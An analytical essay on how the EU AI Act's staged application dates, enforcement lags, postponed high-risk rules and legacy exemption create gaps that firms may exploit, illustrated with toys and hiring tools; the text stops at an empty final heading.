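# Does the order in which staged AI obligations take effect create exploitable gaps?

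## How staged application dates work and how they can leave gaps

A staged law is one whose parts take effect on different dates. Legislators use staging mostly for products and technology. A ban may take effect within months, testing and certification duties a few years later, and penalties on a separate date. The European Union's AI Act, a large example, became law in August 2024, and firms and public bodies will still face deadlines under it in 2030.

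Between the day a legislature adopts a rule and the day the rule binds, firms know about the rule but do not yet have to follow it. Much of this delay is deliberate, because people need time to prepare. The question is how far the order of the dates lets AI systems reach the market without the checks the law intends, and whether firms time their launches to benefit. The answer depends on a few legal terms that sound alike but mean quite different things, which we can explain using the example of a talking teddy bear.

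### The terms, applied to a teddy bear

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) sets new safety rules for toys, including stricter ones on harmful chemicals, and replaces a 2009 directive. It entered into force, meaning it became part of the legal order, on 1 January 2026. Its date of application, when its duties begin to bind toy-makers, is 1 August 2030. For the four years and seven months in between, toy-makers may ignore most of the regulation and follow the 2009 directive. A law can also have several dates of application. The toy regulation's rules on the bodies that assess toys, for example, have applied since January 2026.

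Which rules govern a given bear depends on when its maker or importer places it on the market, meaning supplies it in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), applies this test to each individual item, not to the model. If a factory sells a wholesaler one bear on 31 July 2030 and an identical one the next day, the first falls under the old directive and the second must meet the new regulation. Under the guide, an offer or agreement counts as supply provided the goods already exist, even if they are not physically handed over. So a toy-maker could sign over a warehouse full of old-standard bears to a distributor in July 2030. Bringing purchases or launches forward to escape a rule with a known starting date is called pre-buying. Factory capacity and storage space limit it here, since the bears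 must exist. The AI Act has had no such limit since its 2026 amendment, under which one lawful sale before the date can exempt every later copy of the same, unchanged high-risk system.

Before a toy goes on sale, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the law's requirements. A maker who has followed harmonised standards for all the particular safety requirements may do this in-house. Harmonised standards are technical standards, referenced in the EU's Official Journal, that give a presumption of compliance. Other makers must submit the toy to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out such assessments. A product that goes on sale before this kind of duty starts lacks the assessment the law will later require, though its maker may have tested it privately.

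The toy regulation forbids member states to obstruct the further sale of toys that makers lawfully placed on the market before 1 August 2030. This is a legacy exemption, or grandfathering. It has no sunset date, the day on which an exemption ends and old products must comply too, so a shop may still sell a toy bear in 2035 if its maker lawfully placed it on the market in 2029. The old type-examination certificates, however, expire on 1 February 2031 at the latest. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, can still act against a dangerous bear. "Grace period" is a looser term. It can mean extra time to comply or a time in which breaches go unpunished, and the AI Act's 2026 amendment uses it for the Act's legacy exemption.

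### Why legislators stage duties

Manufacturers need time to redesign their products, which is the reason the toy regulation's preamble gives for its long transition. But much of the transition is needed for others to prepare. Experts must write the standards, and each member state must set up an authority and approve notified bodies, which must then find staff able to judge the products. A testing duty that starts before any of this exists works as a ban. For example, the maker of a toy bear that no standard covers would need a notified body to examine it, but none would be available.

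Rules for assessors therefore usually take effect before duties for makers, and the AI Act follows this order. *Recital 179*, in the Act's preamble, explains that the assessment system had to be working before the Act's main date in August 2026, so the rules on notified bodies started a year earlier. Bans can start even sooner, because refraining from something requires no standard or assessor. The Act's bans started eighteen months before the main date because, according to the same recital, the risks were unacceptable.

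Staged application also has to account for money that people have already spent. *Recital 177* in the European Commission's edition defends the legacy exemption for high-risk AI on grounds of legal certainty, time to adapt and avoiding disruption to the market, including for those already using the systems. That argument is strong for a system built in 2019, when nobody could have known the requirements. It is much weaker for one launched in 2027, three years after the Act's publication. An exemption that runs up to the date of application treats the two alike. The legislators could have set the cut-off at the date of adoption, but then firms launching between the two dates would have faced requirements for which no standards existed. The choice of cut-off is a trade-off, and most of the exploitable gaps in a staged law come from how the legislature settles it.

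### The AI Act's calendar

The Act distinguishes providers, the firms that develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, the organisations that use it. It bans a short list of practices. It places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. Its heaviest requirements fall on high-risk AI systems, which are either AI in listed sensitive uses such as recruitment (Annex III) or AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys (Annex I).

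The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What starts to bind |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; general provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on authorities, notified bodies and penalties |
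| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins for the bans and for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
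| 2 August 2030 | Sunset date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

By early December 2026 the first four dates had passed. The two high-risk dates have moved from August 2026 and August 2027. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have a separate compliance deadline of 2 August 2027, under the provision reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

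### Four kinds of gap

A gap is a period, or a class of products, in which the law does not yet control, or never controls, conduct it is meant to control. Other law usually still applies. The old directive covers toys until August 2030, and general product safety law is a backstop to both the old and new toy rules. AI is more exposed because its high-risk rules have no predecessor. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, existing product laws do not deal with the risks those rules address, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and weak defences against attack.

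A ban can apply before anyone can enforce it. The AI Act's bans applied from February 2025, but enforcement started in August 2026. Recital 179 acknowledges that the bans need enforcement to take full effect, but justifies the early date partly by their effect on other proceedings, such as civil suits. A firm can exploit such a gap by continuing a banned practice and counting on nobody to stop it. It gains little by rushing out a new product, though, because the bans have no exemption for systems already on the market.

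A firm that launches a product a month before testing rules start can sell it untested. That advantage lasts only a month if existing products must comply once the rules apply, but if they are permanently exempt, it lasts as long as the product is sold. The gap then covers every product launched before the rules applied. Economists have best measured this kind of rush to act before a rule starts in the market for heavy trucks, where buyers brought purchases forward ahead of new emission limits.

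Deadlines also slip, usually because the standards or the assessors are missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, gives the sequence for high-risk AI. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards, due by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. By then the legislators had postponed the high-risk duties. The Blue Guide in the Official Journal of the European Union describes product safety as a chain from standards through assessors to market surveillance, in which one weak link puts the whole chain at risk.

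When a legacy exemption covers systems launched before the date of application, as it does for high-risk AI, each month of postponement exempts another month's launches. A postponement may also make further postponement more likely. Firms that expect another delay have less reason to spend money on compliance now, and widespread unreadiness is a good argument for granting one. It is hard to establish from outside whether a given delay has this effect, because missing standards hold back firms that are trying to comply as much as those counting on another delay.

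Finally, related rules can start on different dates, so that activity moves to whatever is not yet covered. Under the European Union's toy regulation, a toy is a high-risk AI system if its AI serves as a safety component and the toy requires a third-party assessment. Such toys must meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028. A talking bear that uses AI only to chat probably escapes them, since chatting is not a safety function. Under the toy regulation, makers must also consider the risks that connected toys pose to mental health, but only from August 2030. For two years, a maker therefore has a reason to use AI for conversation but not for safety functions such as the circuit that stops the battery overheating.

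Legislators can close such gaps by aligning the dates, and sometimes they do. The European Union's 2026 amendment moved AI in machinery from the AI Act's direct scope to the separate machinery regulation. According to its preamble, the matching machinery rules must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the high-risk rules for other regulated products, to "avoid a legal gap".

### When it pays to rush a launch

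A firm's incentive to launch early depends on how the cost of complying compares with the cost of rushing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that complying with a new rule costs a firm €200,000 once for testing and paperwork, plus €50,000 a year. The product will sell for five years after the rule takes effect, so full compliance costs €450,000. The firm can launch just before the rule takes effect, but rushing costs €120,000 in overtime and late fixes.

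| Treatment of products already on the market | Compliance costs if the firm rushes | Saved by rushing | Net of the €120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must comply from the date | €450,000 | €0 | −€120,000 |
| Permanent exemption | €0 | €450,000 | +€330,000 |
| Exemption that ends after two years | €350,000 | €100,000 | −€20,000 |

The two-year exemption greatly weakens the case for rushing because the firm avoids only two annual payments of €50,000 and still pays the €200,000 in the end. Each extra year of exemption saves another €50,000, so rushing becomes profitable once the sunset date is more than about 2.4 years away. If the sunset falls after the product's last sale, the exemption is permanent in practice and the firm avoids the €200,000 as well. Firms with short-lived products therefore benefit most from a distant sunset date.

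The table assumes that the firm complies when the exemption ends, but it could instead withdraw the product and never pay the €200,000. With these numbers, withdrawing after two years is most profitable for a product that earns between €60,000 and €110,000 a year before compliance costs. A sunset date therefore discourages rushing less for marginal products than for those that earn well.

The calculation also omits market pressure to comply. Buyers may demand compliance even when the law doesn't. A hospital or a bank might refuse an exempt product or pay less for it, and the exemption is worth nothing to a firm whose customers insist on the certificate. Reputation also gives firms a reason to comply, especially those that sell many products under one name. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 178*, a copy of another passage from the AI Act's preamble, encourages providers of high-risk systems to comply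 voluntarily during the transition. This encouragement may have some effect where buyers are paying attention.

Product liability also applies before the date of application. Under EU law, a producer must pay for harm from a defective product, even without proof of fault, if the injured person proves the damage, the defect and the causal link. The Blue Guide lists this liability as one of the incentives to comply with safety rules. Proving a defect in an opaque AI system may be hard, so liability is probably a weaker deterrent for AI than for simple products such as teddy bears.

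Interest makes rushing more attractive, because at 7 per cent a year, delaying a €200,000 payment by two years is worth about €25,000. That roughly cancels the €20,000 loss in the last row of the table.

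## The AI Act's bans: binding from February 2025, enforceable later

Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices that legislators considered too dangerous to allow, such as social scoring, seriously harmful manipulation and software that infers employees' emotions. Providers and deployers had to stop these practices by 2 February 2025. For the next eighteen months, authorities probably had no power under the Act to check compliance.

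### The ban, the fines and the inspectors

The Act's bans, fines and inspection powers are in separate chapters that took effect on different dates. The bans came first, and the chapter on penalties followed on 2 August 2025. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The chapter on market surveillance, which authorities need to build a case, took effect on 2 August 2026. Their powers include remote monitoring, access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and the right to request corrections, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

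In early 2025 it was unclear whether the bans could be enforced from August of that year. The Commission's guidelines said that governance, enforcement and penalties would all start then. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that market surveillance starts a year later, on the default date, because Article 113 does not list it among the chapters that start early. The penalties chapter does start early, but on this reading it only obliges member states to write rules on fines. If that is right, an authority in October 2025 might have had a list of fines but no right to open an investigation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that a Commission press release of 30 July 2026 announced the start of enforcement for the bans, which fits this reading.

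A firm that used a banned system in 2025 and stopped before August 2026 may escape a penalty. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act at EU level, has five years to act from the day of an infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. That limit alone would allow action on a March 2025 infringement until March 2030. But an authority cannot normally impose a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct, so infringements in the first six months, when the Act had a ban but no penalties chapter, seem to carry little risk of one. Firms that continued past August 2026 face a much greater risk.

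Recital 179 gives civil suits as a reason for the bans' early start. These suits were possible at once, even without action by a regulator, because national courts apply EU regulations directly and don't have to wait for a national law. From February 2025, an employee who lost a job partly because of emotion-reading software could argue before a labour court that the employer had used a prohibited system. A company could refuse to pay for such a system on the same ground.

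It is hard to establish how often anyone has done this. Employment disputes often settle, many lower-court judgments go unpublished, and a vendor that withdraws a product after a lawyer's letter has no reason to announce it. Regulators' actions are easier to follow, and no fine or investigation under Article 5 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, but they went to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first enforcement test. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) that the Commission was by then facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Investigations take time, though, so four months without a fine is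 weak evidence that the bans don't work.

The early date still seems defensible to me compared with the realistic alternative, a ban that started together with its inspectors in August 2026, which would have left employees with no claim under the Act until then. The chosen order mainly disadvantaged firms that obeyed. A vendor that withdrew a product in February 2025 could lose customers for a year and a half to one that didn't.

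### Who was there to enforce

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the notified bodies. Most missed the deadline. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that nine of the 27 states had named both. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Of the EU's five largest economies, only Italy had named both.

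At least 21 states missed the original deadline, rather than the 18 this implies. Finland, Italy and Slovenia are among the nine, but their laws took effect between October 2025 and January 2026.

The Commission's list of the contact points that each state must name grew even more slowly. It included seven states shortly after the deadline, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), and eight in March 2026, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). Three of the eight were still waiting for a final national decision. The list probably understates progress, since it left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counts as complete.

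An entry that lists a country as done can still mislead. The institute lists Denmark as done, under a law in force since August 2025, but a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not named its national supervisor and had no route for complaints. Both may be right if the 2025 law covers the bans but not the transparency duties, which had just taken effect.

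The total has probably risen since June, when Poland's bill had passed the lower house and Germany's was waiting for parliament. But a named authority still needs staff who can examine an AI system, and it must agree with its counterparts on what the rules mean. Ireland has spread the work over 15 existing bodies. In March 2026, national officials admitted that there was no quick solution to the differences in structure and capacity (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*).

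The effect on a firm depends on where it sells. An authority can act against a system on its own national market, so a vendor with customers across the EU has to consider every authority that is operating. A vendor that sells only in a state without an operating authority can largely ignore the threat of a fine. The Commission may bring an infringement procedure against the state, but that procedure does not penalize the vendor.

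The 2026 amendment closes part of this gap. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The best-known chatbots therefore have a supervisor whatever national governments do, while a small company's tool for monitoring staff usually still depends on those governments for supervision.

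### Uses just outside the ban

The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. A call centre may not use software to detect anger in its agents' voices, but it may use the same software on callers.

The provider of the caller version had very little to do under the Act in 2025. It had to ensure its staff's AI literacy, a duty that began on the same day as the bans and has since been softened by the 2026 amendment. Since August 2026 the call centre has had to tell callers about the system. The high-risk rules, which legislators have postponed to December 2027, will add requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. Data protection law applied to both versions throughout.

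| Use | From February 2025 | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition on staff or pupils | Ban | Ban, with market surveillance powers | No change |
| Emotion recognition on customers | AI literacy only | Deployer must inform people | High-risk rules for new systems |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Ban with narrow exceptions | Same ban, with market surveillance powers | No change |
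| Police searches of recorded footage | AI literacy only | No new duty specific to this use | High-risk rules for new systems; older ones by August 2030 |

The delay matters more for emotion recognition than for most high-risk uses. Providers will assess most Annex III systems themselves, and only biometric systems, including those for emotion recognition, may need assessment by a notified body. So the products closest to the ban will go from almost no check under the Act to potentially the strictest one on a single day, and a provider that launches before then may never face that check.

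An early ban could therefore steer products towards this class. A vendor that lost the staff market in February 2025 could sell the same model to the same call centres for use on callers. The ban would have pushed vendors that way under any timetable, but because the Act's controls on the caller version came later, the vendor could sell it without first paying for an assessment. This advantage is smaller than it may seem, because the caller version had no such costs before the ban either.

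It is hard to tell whether vendors took this route. The Act's database of high-risk systems could eventually reveal some that did, but there is little to register until the high-risk classification applies, and exempt systems may never appear in it. More simply, an employer could buy the caller version and use it on staff. That would break the ban, which covers use as well as sale, but until August 2026 nobody was in a position to inspect the employer.

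The AI Act's rules on police facial recognition depend on how soon after filming people are identified. Article 5 bans live identification in public spaces for law enforcement, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack, and then generally only with prior authorisation. The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk instead. Once the high-risk rules apply, police who search footage for a particular suspect will generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority within 48 hours. Until then, the Act does not require that authorisation, and a force that may not scan a crowd live can record it and run the same matching software the next day.

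The legislators anticipated part of this by defining live identification to include short delays, so a pause of a few minutes probably doesn't get around the ban. Police must also follow data protection law, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and national law may be stricter.

The facial recognition gap is at least temporary, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, no matter how early the police bought them. Software that infers callers' emotions has no such deadline if a private firm uses it.

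### The 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images

The original list did not explicitly ban "nudifiers", apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude ones. Parliament and the Council of member state governments added this ban in the 2026 amendment, along with one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. In the preamble, they cite the widespread use of such systems and the severe harm they cause, particularly to women and children.

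Providers may not supply a system intended to make the material. They also may not supply one whose design makes the material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards reliably prevent that. An ordinary image generator is therefore illegal if users can reliably get it to undress a photograph of a real person and the provider has done little to stop them. Safeguards could include safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

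For adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons or edits that leave the degree of exposure unchanged.

While the text was still being negotiated, Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe objected that providers could not know which safeguards would count as "effective", and warned that checking consent could itself threaten privacy (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). The first objection is partly resolved in the final text, under which safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers therefore have a benchmark, though it will change as the technology does. The second objection still stands, because an app that makes intimate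 images with consent must have a way to collect and demonstrate that consent, and its provider may end up with sensitive records of who agreed to what.

The starting date was also in dispute. In April 2026 Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, thought the ban could apply as early as July, Soares reports. The Council wanted a date around February 2027, which Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, said would leave "almost one year of harm". Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), 128 days after the amendment entered into force.

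The complaint has some force even against this compromise. The legislators explain in the preamble why providers of existing systems got four months to start marking AI-generated content, but they give no reason for the ban's date. Providers of general image generators probably needed time to build and test filters, but providers of apps made to undress people had nothing to prepare. The legislators could have banned those apps in July and given everyone else until December. Other law did apply in the meantime, including criminal law on child abuse material.

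As with the earlier bans, providers gained little by rushing out a new product, since a nudifier launched in November could earn only a few weeks' revenue. Providers of existing apps, however, had a strong incentive to keep selling until the last day. In the first week of December 2026, it was too early to tell how many of those apps had closed.

The interval may still have lasting effects, because each month of sales before the ban added to the copies in circulation, and a program downloaded in November still works in January. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so the ban doesn't apply to a teenager who runs such a program on a classmate's photograph. Only other laws, mainly criminal law, can deal with that use.

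Unlike the 2025 bans, this one took effect when investigators already had their powers. In practice, its enforcement depends on who made the app. The AI Office can act if the image generator runs on the provider's own general-purpose model or is part of a very large platform. National authorities are responsible for a nudifier that a small firm has built on someone else's open model. In June, a third of member states had those authorities fully in place.

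## The AI Act's high-risk rules: the delay and the exemption for systems already on the market

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover software that ranks job applicants. Its provider must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and assess all of this before the first sale. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which lawyers usually call the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that, on 27 July. It moved the start for hiring tools and other sensitive uses to 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. Makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as toys, got a twelve-month delay, to 2 August 2028. The Act largely exempts systems sold before the rules start, so the delay also extends this exemption to systems sold in the meantime.

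### Why the standards and the authorities were late

Legislators explain in recital 40 of the amendment that they delayed the high-risk rules because standards and guidance were missing and member states were slow to set up their authorities.

The Commission requested the standards more than a year before Parliament and Council signed the Act, so the committees began writing tests for requirements that legislators were still negotiating. The committees then missed both of their 2025 deadlines. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, only the standard on quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, had come out.

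Standards are voluntary, but the Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the Act gives no figure. A firm that chooses its own way of measuring a hiring tool's accuracy cannot know whether an inspector will accept it. If it follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies.

Only a third of member states had named both of their authorities by June 2026. The missing authorities matter less for hiring tools, because providers assess these tools in-house and don't need anyone's approval to sell them.

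The shortage of assessors mainly affects product makers. Legislators therefore let notified bodies that already examine toys or medical devices assess the AI in them too, under certain conditions. According to recital 18 of the amendment, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, half a year before the AI duties for those products start. The matching article is less clear because it only requires these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If the recital is right, the interim power helps only makers who seek an assessment early, and the rest depend on the authorities approving the bodies' applications within about six months.

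### Why the new dates are fixed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that standards, guidelines or other support were adequate. The rules would apply six months after that decision for sensitive uses and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. Without such a decision, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For sensitive uses such as hiring tools, the Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027 to bring about an earlier start.

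Many governments disliked the conditional start date. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects their views from February, Germany objected that a flexible date would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. It also asked which criteria would make support "adequate", and preferred a fixed twelve-month extension for all high-risk systems. Denmark, Estonia and Ireland also favoured fixed dates. Parliament rejected the conditional start as well, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Legislators then made the Commission's fallback dates the only dates, so the rules will not start early even if every standard is ready by spring 2027.

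A fixed date helps firms plan for compliance, but it also helps them time a launch to avoid the rules. Under the Commission's proposal, a firm hoping to sell a system before the rules started might have had only six months' warning. Instead, firms have known the exact date since July 2026.

Because the dates are fixed, the rules would also start without the standards if those were late again, unless legislators amended the Act a second time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, expects little from the extra time, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". If that is right, firms will have the same complaints in 2027 and may well ask for another postponement.

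Austria instead proposed starting the high-risk rules on time in August 2026 and postponing only the penalties. Until the penalties applied, authorities could have advised firms or ordered corrections. The cut-off for the legacy exemption would probably also have stayed at August 2026, so systems launched in the following sixteen months would not have become exempt. But providers would have had binding duties without standards, and could have faced lawsuits over those duties even without fines.

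The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing, although Austria's proposal was one. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments altered neither the requirements nor the range of AI systems they covered. The amendments did leave the categories of covered systems unchanged, but they changed which individual products must comply. For example, a hiring tool first sold in March 2027 would have had to comply under the original dates, but now may never have to.

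### Duties that bind nobody yet

The amendment postpones only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, which cover the classification of systems as high-risk, the requirements for them, and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment and registration, in a later section of the same chapter, and those on monitoring and incident reports, in another chapter, started to apply on 2 August 2026.

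The articles that require providers to assess their systems, register them in the EU database and report serious incidents already apply, but only to providers of "high-risk AI systems". Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part, and the list of sensitive uses in Annex III takes effect only through it. Until December 2027, therefore, no system has high-risk status and these articles bind no one, including the provider of a hiring tool. Recital 39 supports this reading, since it assumes that systems sold before that date need no certification.

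The consequences are greatest for incident reporting. Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. But if a provider discovers in 2027 that its hiring tool has been rejecting applicants with disabilities, the Act does not oblige it to tell any authority. The provider does not have to register the tool in the database either, so authorities will not have a list of the systems already in use when the rules start.

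Legislators excluded one part of Article 6 from the postponement: the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission missed the February 2026 deadline for these guidelines. Denmark pointed out during the negotiations that a general postponement would also have given the Commission more time.

### How the exemption works

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, if a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules started, the Act applies to its operators only once the design undergoes "significant changes" on or after the starting date. Operators include the provider, the distributors and the organisations that use the system, so this legacy exemption seems to belong to the system and not to the firm that first sold it. If so, a second firm could probably buy the rights to an exempt tool in 2028 and go on selling it.

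The cut-off is the "date of application of Chapter III". Parts of that chapter have applied since August 2025, but the amendment makes sense only if the phrase means the date the high-risk rules start to apply. On that reading, the cut-off is 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under recital 39, if a provider has lawfully placed "at least one individual unit" on the market before the cut-off date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A software firm therefore needs only one customer before that date. The Commission's original proposal already contained this wording, which departs from the item-by-item test that applies to teddy bears and other goods.

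The single-unit rule is in the recital, not the article. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let them override the text. Here the two are compatible, so a court would probably follow the recital. Still, a provider that plans to rely on the exemption for ten years takes some legal risk.

A system does not have to be sold to qualify for the exemption. The Act's definitions cover free supply as long as it is part of a commercial activity, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A free pilot with one employer could therefore count. The exemption also covers systems that an organisation has put into service for its own use, so a bank that builds its own hiring tool and starts using it in November 2027 qualifies.

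However, the first sale must be lawful. This condition appears only in the recital, but in a dispute an applicant or an authority could use it to argue that a tool its provider had trained on unlawfully collected data was never lawfully on the market and so never became exempt.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems already on the market that are "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. Soares gives the date as 31 December 2030, but that is the Act's deadline for AI in the EU's large border and security databases. The Act defines intended use by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The 2030 deadline clearly applies to a tool advertised to job centres, but it is less clear whether it applies to one advertised to "employers" in general and then bought by a city council.

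Apart from the bans, almost none of the Act applies to an exempt system. Its provider does not have to report incidents. Employers who use it have no duty under the Act to arrange human oversight or inform applicants, and applicants have no right under the Act to an explanation. Read literally, Article 111(2) would even release a call centre from the duty to tell callers that it analyses their emotions, which started in August 2026. A court would probably not read it that way, since nothing suggests that legislators wanted this.

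### Two identical hiring tools

Suppose two rival firms develop hiring tools that work the same way. The first firm sells its tool to a retailer on 30 November 2027. The second firm's contract takes a few days longer, so it makes its first sale on 3 December.

| | First sold 30 November 2027 | First sold 3 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment before sale | None | By the provider |
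| Registration in the EU database | None | Required |
| Copies sold to new private customers in 2029 | Exempt | Must comply |
| Employer's duty to tell applicants about the tool | None under the Act | Required |
| Report of a serious incident | None under the Act | Required |
| Significant change to the design in 2029 | Full compliance from then on | New assessment |
| Version intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | Must comply from the first sale |

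The two tools carry the same risk for an applicant. If the first firm does not change its tool significantly, it can still sell the tool to private employers in 2035 without the assessment its rival had to carry out. The retailer also has fewer duties than a competitor that chose the other tool.

If the first firm sells a second copy on 3 December, that copy is also exempt because it is the same type as the one sold in November. A single contract in November therefore exempts every later copy. Without it, the firm would have to comply like its rival.

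Proving when a provider first sold its tool could be difficult because there is no official record of the date. An authority would have to rely on invoices and contracts. The law does not specify how a provider must prove the date of a free pilot.

### What counts as a change in software

Terms such as "unit", "type" and "model" come from the regulation of physical goods, such as washing machines, which factories make in thousands of identical copies under one model number. Many providers of hiring software instead run one system on their own servers and give each customer a login. There are no separate units, so a customer who signs up in 2029 uses the same system as one who joined in 2027. Under the single-unit rule, that system clearly counts as already on the market.

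It is harder to tell when the design has changed, and the recital is inconsistent on this point. It exempts later units "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", which, read strictly, could mean that any bug fix ends the exemption. But it then requires full compliance only after a "significant change". The article uses "significant changes", and it prevails over the recital.

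According to recital 177 of the original Act, a significant change means in substance the same as a "substantial modification", a term that the Act defines. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. This definition assumes that there was an initial assessment, and an exempt system never had one. Every update is therefore unplanned, and the question becomes whether it affects the compliance of a system that never had to comply. The most workable reading is probably to ask whether the update would matter for accuracy, bias or oversight if the requirements applied. For a hiring tool, that gives results like these:

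| Update | Does it end the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Security patch or new screen layout | Probably not |
| Monthly retraining on recent applications | Unclear, since it can change who gets rejected |
| Replacing the underlying language model | Probably yes |
| Scoring video interviews as well as CVs | Probably yes |
| Using the tool to decide on promotions | Yes, if the provider now intends that use |

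Weekly updates make this harder. A provider that releases one every week will have made over a hundred by the end of 2029. Each may be too small to count, even if together they produce a very different tool. Neither Article 111 nor the definition addresses whether small changes should be assessed together. The provider judges first, and an authority that disagrees would have to establish what the tool was like on 1 December 2027. That may be difficult because an exempt provider does not have to keep the technical documentation that would show it.

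The Commission said in its proposal that it would write guidelines on substantial modification. These could settle how to treat accumulated updates, and will largely determine how long the exemption lasts in practice. A strict test would end the exemption for most actively developed software within a year or two, but a lenient one could let a provider rebuild its product gradually and never comply.

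The exemption also gives providers a reason not to improve their tools. A firm that finds its ranking unfair to older applicants may need to retrain the model, and could lose the exemption by doing so. Makers of medical devices have a similar reason to freeze their designs under the EU's device rules. By contrast, providers that have complied can describe planned changes in their initial assessment and then make them without a new one. Article 43 allows this for systems that continue to learn.

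Freezing a tool is difficult if it runs on another company's language model. AI companies regularly retire old models, and a provider that has to switch to a new one has probably made a significant change. The exemption is therefore likely to last longest for tools that run on the provider's own, older technology.

### The dispute over the exemption

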